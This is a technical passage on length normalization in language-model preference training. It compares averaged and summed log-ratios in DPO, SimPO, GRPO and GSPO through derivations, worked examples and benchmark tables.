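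Averaged log-ratios are much smaller than summed ones, so β has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts a summed β to an averaged one by multiplying it by a typical response length from the training data. The two losses then agree on any pair where both responses have that length. For example, an averaged β of 5 corresponds to a summed β of 0.05 for responses of 100 tokens and 0.0005 for responses of 10,000 tokens.

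Prignano and colleagues average the log-ratios so that length itself doesn't affect the reward gap between two responses. Lu and colleagues developed SamPO with the same aim, although summing causes no such bias at DPO's exact optimum. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) gives a different reason for averaging, which is that 447 of its 647 preference pairs concern style, and without averaging a model could win those on length alone.

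Averaging doesn't fully prevent a model from lowering the loss by becoming more likely to stop. This can still happen if the shorter response is always preferred, because raising the log-probability of the end token by 1 adds 0.05 to the average for a 20-token response and only 0.005 for a 200-token one.

### The target of the averaged loss

Assume again that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, and that the model can fit every margin. The loss is then lowest when the difference in averaged log-ratios, times β, equals the difference in reward for every pair. So there is a constant k, the same for all responses to the prompt, such that

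(β/|y|) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r(x, y) − k

Solving for the probability gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( |y| (r(x, y) − k) / β )

The constant k must make the probabilities add up to 1. Their sum falls steadily as k rises, so if length is capped, exactly one value of k works. In the tilted distribution, the corresponding constant multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, but here k is multiplied by the response's length, so it affects long responses more. Responses with a reward above k become more likely than under the reference model, and those with a reward below k become less likely. Both changes are larger for longer responses.

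Take three responses with lengths of 10, 20 and 10 tokens. With β = 10, averaging treats the 10-token responses as summing would with β = 1. The constant k comes out at 0.774:

| Response | Length | Reward | Reference model | Summed, β = 1 | Averaged, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.535 | 0.501 |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.268 | 0.314 |
| Third | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.197 | 0.184 |

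The first two responses have equal rewards. Summing keeps their reference odds of 2:1, but averaging changes the odds to about 1.6:1, so the averaged target fails the equal-reward test. In general, averaging multiplies the reference odds of two responses with the same reward r by exp((|y_1| − |y_2|)(r − k)/β). The odds stay the same if the responses have equal lengths or if r = k.

A constant reward still gives back the reference model. As with unequal token weights, this means there is no response-level prior unless all responses have the same length.

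The distortion grows with response length. At β = 5, a reward 0.01 above k multiplies a response's probability by 2.7 if the response has 500 tokens and by about 500 million if it has 10,000. Training usually stops long before reaching such an extreme target. Prignano and colleagues, for example, trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

SimPO's target does not include the reference model. With γ = 0, an exact fit gives π(y | x) = exp(|y| (r − k)/β), and the three responses get probabilities of 0.528, 0.278 and 0.194 regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. If this formula held for all possible strings, a nonsensical response would be as likely as a fluent one of the same length and reward. A SimPO model stays fluent because training starts from a fluent model and stops early, and because the loss is computed only on responses in the training pairs.

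### Reward per token

The constant k has a meaning of its own. Call the averaged target π_k. By its definition, |y| (r − k) equals β log (π_k/π_ref) for every response. Average both sides over responses from any model π and divide by that model's expected length:

( E[|y| r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) / E[|y|] = k − β KL(π ‖ π_k) / E[|y|]

The last term is zero when π equals π_k and lowers the right side otherwise. So k is the maximum of the ratio on the left, and only the averaged target reaches it. In the example, the averaged target has an expected |y| r of 11.30, a KL penalty of 1.12 and an expected length of 13.14 tokens, which gives a ratio of 0.774. The ratio is 0.770 for the summed target and 0.667 for the reference model.

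The averaged loss therefore has a coherent objective, though not the standard one. It treats the reward that labelers' choices imply for a whole response as a reward per token, so the response's total reward is that value times its length. The model maximizes total reward, minus the ordinary response-level KL penalty, per token written. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry rewards doesn't affect the model, because adding a constant to all rewards only raises k by the same amount.

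This is the text version of an average-cost problem in control theory, where a system runs forever and the controller minimizes its cost per step. Imagine that the model answers the same prompt again and again, returning to the prompt whenever it finishes. Its long-run net earnings per token are the ratio above. The desirabilities satisfy

exp(k/β) z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) z(sa)

with z(y) = exp(|y| r/β) for a finished response and z(x) = 1 at the prompt. Compared with the recursion for the tilted distribution, each token now costs k, and k has to be just high enough that a new response is worth nothing on balance. Todorov's linearly solvable problems take the same form when they run forever. The desirabilities are an eigenvector, and the eigenvalue gives the best average cost.

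Control theorists use averages per step partly because totals can be infinite on an endless run. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* connects this to text by treating an endless string as an infinitely long trajectory in the token-level view. But averaging the log-ratios doesn't guarantee that an optimum exists. Suppose again that the reference model stops with probability 0.01 after each token and the reward is c per token. With summed log-ratios, the optimum exists if β is large enough. With averaged log-ratios, |y| r is c|y|², which eventually outgrows any exponential decay in the probability of long responses, so no value of k works at any β unless length is capped. If annotators prefer longer responses without limit, averaging makes the exact target worse.

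A reinforcement-learning objective with an averaged penalty has a different optimum. Suppose we maximize the average of r − (β/|y|) log (π/π_ref). Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( |y| (r − λ)/β − 1 )

where λ is a new normalizing constant. In the three-response example, the probabilities become 0.377, 0.484 and 0.139, so the 20-token response is now more likely than the 10-token response with the same reward. Each nat of divergence costs half as much on a response that is twice as long, and the model moves probability to where it is cheap. This objective rewards length much more strongly than the averaged DPO loss does.

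### Longer good responses and shorter bad ones

The averaged target can change response lengths even if rewards have nothing to do with length. Take the same reference model, whose responses average 100 tokens without the end token. At every length, half the responses are good and have a reward of 1, and half are bad and have a reward of 0. Solving for k gives 0.952:

| | Summed, β = 0.1 | Averaged, β = 10 |
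|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good response | 99.995% | 95.5% |
| Mean length of good responses | 100 | 190 |
| Mean length of bad responses | 100 | 10 |

With summed log-ratios, the optimum keeps the reference model's length distribution for both good and bad responses. With averaged log-ratios, good responses nearly double in length, because each extra token gains slightly more than k. Bad responses lose 0.952 at every token, so almost all that remain are very short. Bad responses are still more common than under the summed target, because a very short one loses little.

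Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) report a failure of this kind in practice in *REFA*. They found that models trained with length normalization learn to cut low-quality responses short instead of learning from their content, and they treat this as a shortcut around the objective. In the example above, however, even a perfectly trained model shortens bad responses, so better optimization wouldn't remove the effect.

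REFA's remedy adds a loss term that acts on the probability of the end token. It also lets developers tune a model to a particular token budget. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REFA reached a win rate of 60.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 52.2% after correcting for length.

### Weighting the loss instead of the log-ratio

A developer who only wants to stop long responses from dominating training can divide the loss by length and leave the log-ratios summed. In Zhang's least-squares regression on rewards, the target is still the tilted distribution if an exact fit is possible, because that distribution makes every error zero, regardless of how the errors are weighted.

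In the three-response example, the weighted regression would give the "Summed" column and keep the 2:1 odds. The same reasoning applies to DPO, where multiplying a pair's loss by a positive number doesn't change the margin that minimizes that pair's expected loss.

The weights matter when a network can't fit every response exactly. The squared error of a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as that of a 1,000-token response, so the network fits short responses more closely. The weighting affects which errors remain, and its effect shrinks as the fit improves.

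### Length weights in reinforcement learning

GRPO also divides by length when it averages the loss over the tokens of each response, before averaging over the group. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) compares this with the loss of Dr. GRPO, which divides by a fixed constant instead of each response's length. If two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5 each, GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, while Dr. GRPO gives all the tokens equal weight. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Dr. GRPO's changes make the gradient noisier.

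It is less clear whether GRPO's division makes responses longer overall. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO encourages longer responses only when correct responses are longer than incorrect ones. Adding up the weights shows why. In a response of T tokens with advantage A, the end token gets A/T and the other tokens together get A − A/T. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total weight on continuing is minus the sum of the A/T terms, which is positive if the correct responses are longer. This is compatible with the lighter penalty on long wrong answers, because that penalty affects the odds among wrong answers, while the sum measures the pressure to continue across the whole group.

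Dividing by length need not change the target distribution if the reward already includes the KL penalty for the whole response. Let A(y) be a response's penalized reward minus the average penalized reward. If the model can adjust every response's probability separately, the length-divided update is zero only when A(y)/|y| is the same number c for all responses. Then A(y) = c|y|, and averaging both sides gives 0 = c E[|y|], so c = 0. Every response therefore has the same penalized reward, which happens only under the tilted distribution. This argument assumes an exact average and no division by the standard deviation.

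The route to that point can still be a bad one. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, studied the expected length-weighted update without a KL penalty and found a case where it lowers the success rate:

| Outcome | Steps | Probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0.1 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 1 | 0.1 | +0.0090 |
| Long success | 100 | 0.8 | −0.0071 |

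The short success gets a hundred times the weight of the long one, so most of the probability it gains comes from the long one. The logit of failure also falls, but by less than that of the long success, and the probability of failure rises. With these probabilities, this happens only if the long success takes at least 33 times as many steps as the short one. If all successes have one length and all failures have another, a small enough update always raises the success rate.

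Schwab also proves that this update is generally not the gradient of any objective. Subtracting a length-weighted average reward instead of the ordinary average gives the update an objective, E[R/T]/E[1/T], where R is the reward and T is the number of steps. In the example, this ratio is 0.991, well above the true success rate of 0.9, because the one-step success dominates both averages. The averaged DPO loss has the opposite bias because it multiplies rewards by length.

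A training method can move in a flawed direction at one point and still end up better than the alternative. In a simulated branching process, length-weighted training first lost reward, then recovered and overtook the unweighted version.

Schwab cites 2026 work by Ding and colleagues on when an update can be both a correct gradient and neutral towards length. These two aims conflict. Suppose two responses of different lengths earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The gradient of the average reward is the sum of two terms, one for each response. Dividing each term by its response's length changes their proportions, so the sum points in a different direction unless the terms are parallel. An update of this form must therefore weight all responses equally to get the right direction for every reward function, which means longer responses contribute more token gradients.

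*Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* contains a related impossibility result about adding up token scores. No set of nonnegative weights can both limit the effect of a small offset repeated at every token, however long the response is, and preserve the effect of one decisive token. If every token's weight is at least some fixed positive amount, the weights add up to at least that amount times the length, so the repeated offset's total effect grows without limit. For a response of 1,000 tokens, summing turns an offset of 0.01 per token into 10. Averaging keeps it at 0.01 but shrinks a single score of 3 to 0.003.

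Some algorithms divide by the total number of tokens in all the responses instead of averaging over each response separately. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the correct responses in a group then have more influence than the incorrect ones if they are longer, and less if they are shorter. Prignano and colleagues chose this method for Limite's reinforcement learning, though they acknowledge that both methods have length-dependent biases. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues observe that response length changes very differently under different algorithms.

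Averaged log-ratios also appear when developers train on responses from an older version of the model. The exact correction weights each response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The GSPO algorithm uses the T-th root of this ratio to reduce noise, where T is the number of tokens in the response. *ReSPO* (2026) describes the resulting length bias. If the new model's log-probability is higher by 0.01 per token, the exact correction is 2.7 for a 100-token response and about 22,000 for a 1,000-token response, but GSPO uses 1.01 for both. The weighted samples resemble those of the old model more closely as responses get longer.

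### Benchmark results

SimPO often beats DPO on chat benchmarks. Huang and colleagues compared the two on two versions of Llama 3 8B when they tested their attention-based token weights. They also tried an averaged version of their own method:

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, fine-tuned | DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
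| Base, fine-tuned | SimPO | 32.3% | 29.1% | 6.13 | 47.0% |
| Instruct | DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| Instruct | SimPO | 56.8% | 47.7% | 6.51 | 54.9% |
| Instruct | Attention weights, summed | 60.8% | 58.3% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| Instruct | Attention weights, averaged | 62.0% | 55.7% | 6.79 | 44.6% |

SimPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but worse on MT-Bench. Averaging can't explain all of the gains, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), SimPO without averaging had a length-controlled win rate of 30.5% on a Mistral model, against 20.3% for DPO. On a Llama model, the figures were 42.4% and 40.2%.

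The last two rows of the table better isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate by about one point and lowered the other three scores, Arena-Hard the most. Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2 to compensate for dividing by length. Responses in their data averaged about 360 tokens, and multiplying 0.005 by that length gives 1.8, so a badly scaled β probably didn't cause the lower scores. They suspect that the averaged loss maximizes reward per token even when that lowers total reward. This explanation fits the meaning of k, but they didn't test it, and the result comes from a single model.

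Im and colleagues also tested their length-normalized DPO without its extra penalty. It scored 0.4 to 1.6 points below ordinary DPO on the first version of AlpacaEval for all three of their models. These gaps are small, and differences in learning rate may account for some of them.

The Limite results suggest that averaging doesn't reliably stop responses from growing. Prignano and colleagues tested each checkpoint with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Before the DPO stage, the limit hardly mattered. Afterwards it mattered a great deal:

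| Benchmark | Before DPO, 64k | Before DPO, 128k | After DPO, 64k | After DPO, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2% | 59.4% | 52.3% | 66.0% |

DPO improved scores on all seven mathematics benchmarks with the higher limit but reduced them on four with the lower limit. Most likely, the model had started to write much longer solutions and often reached the lower limit before finishing, although the two sets of tests also differed in how many requests ran at once. The preferred responses in its training pairs came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that the larger model's response was usually longer in the Qwen pairs it examined. If that also holds here, the labels favoured longer responses, and averaging the log-ratios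 leaves that preference in the reward.
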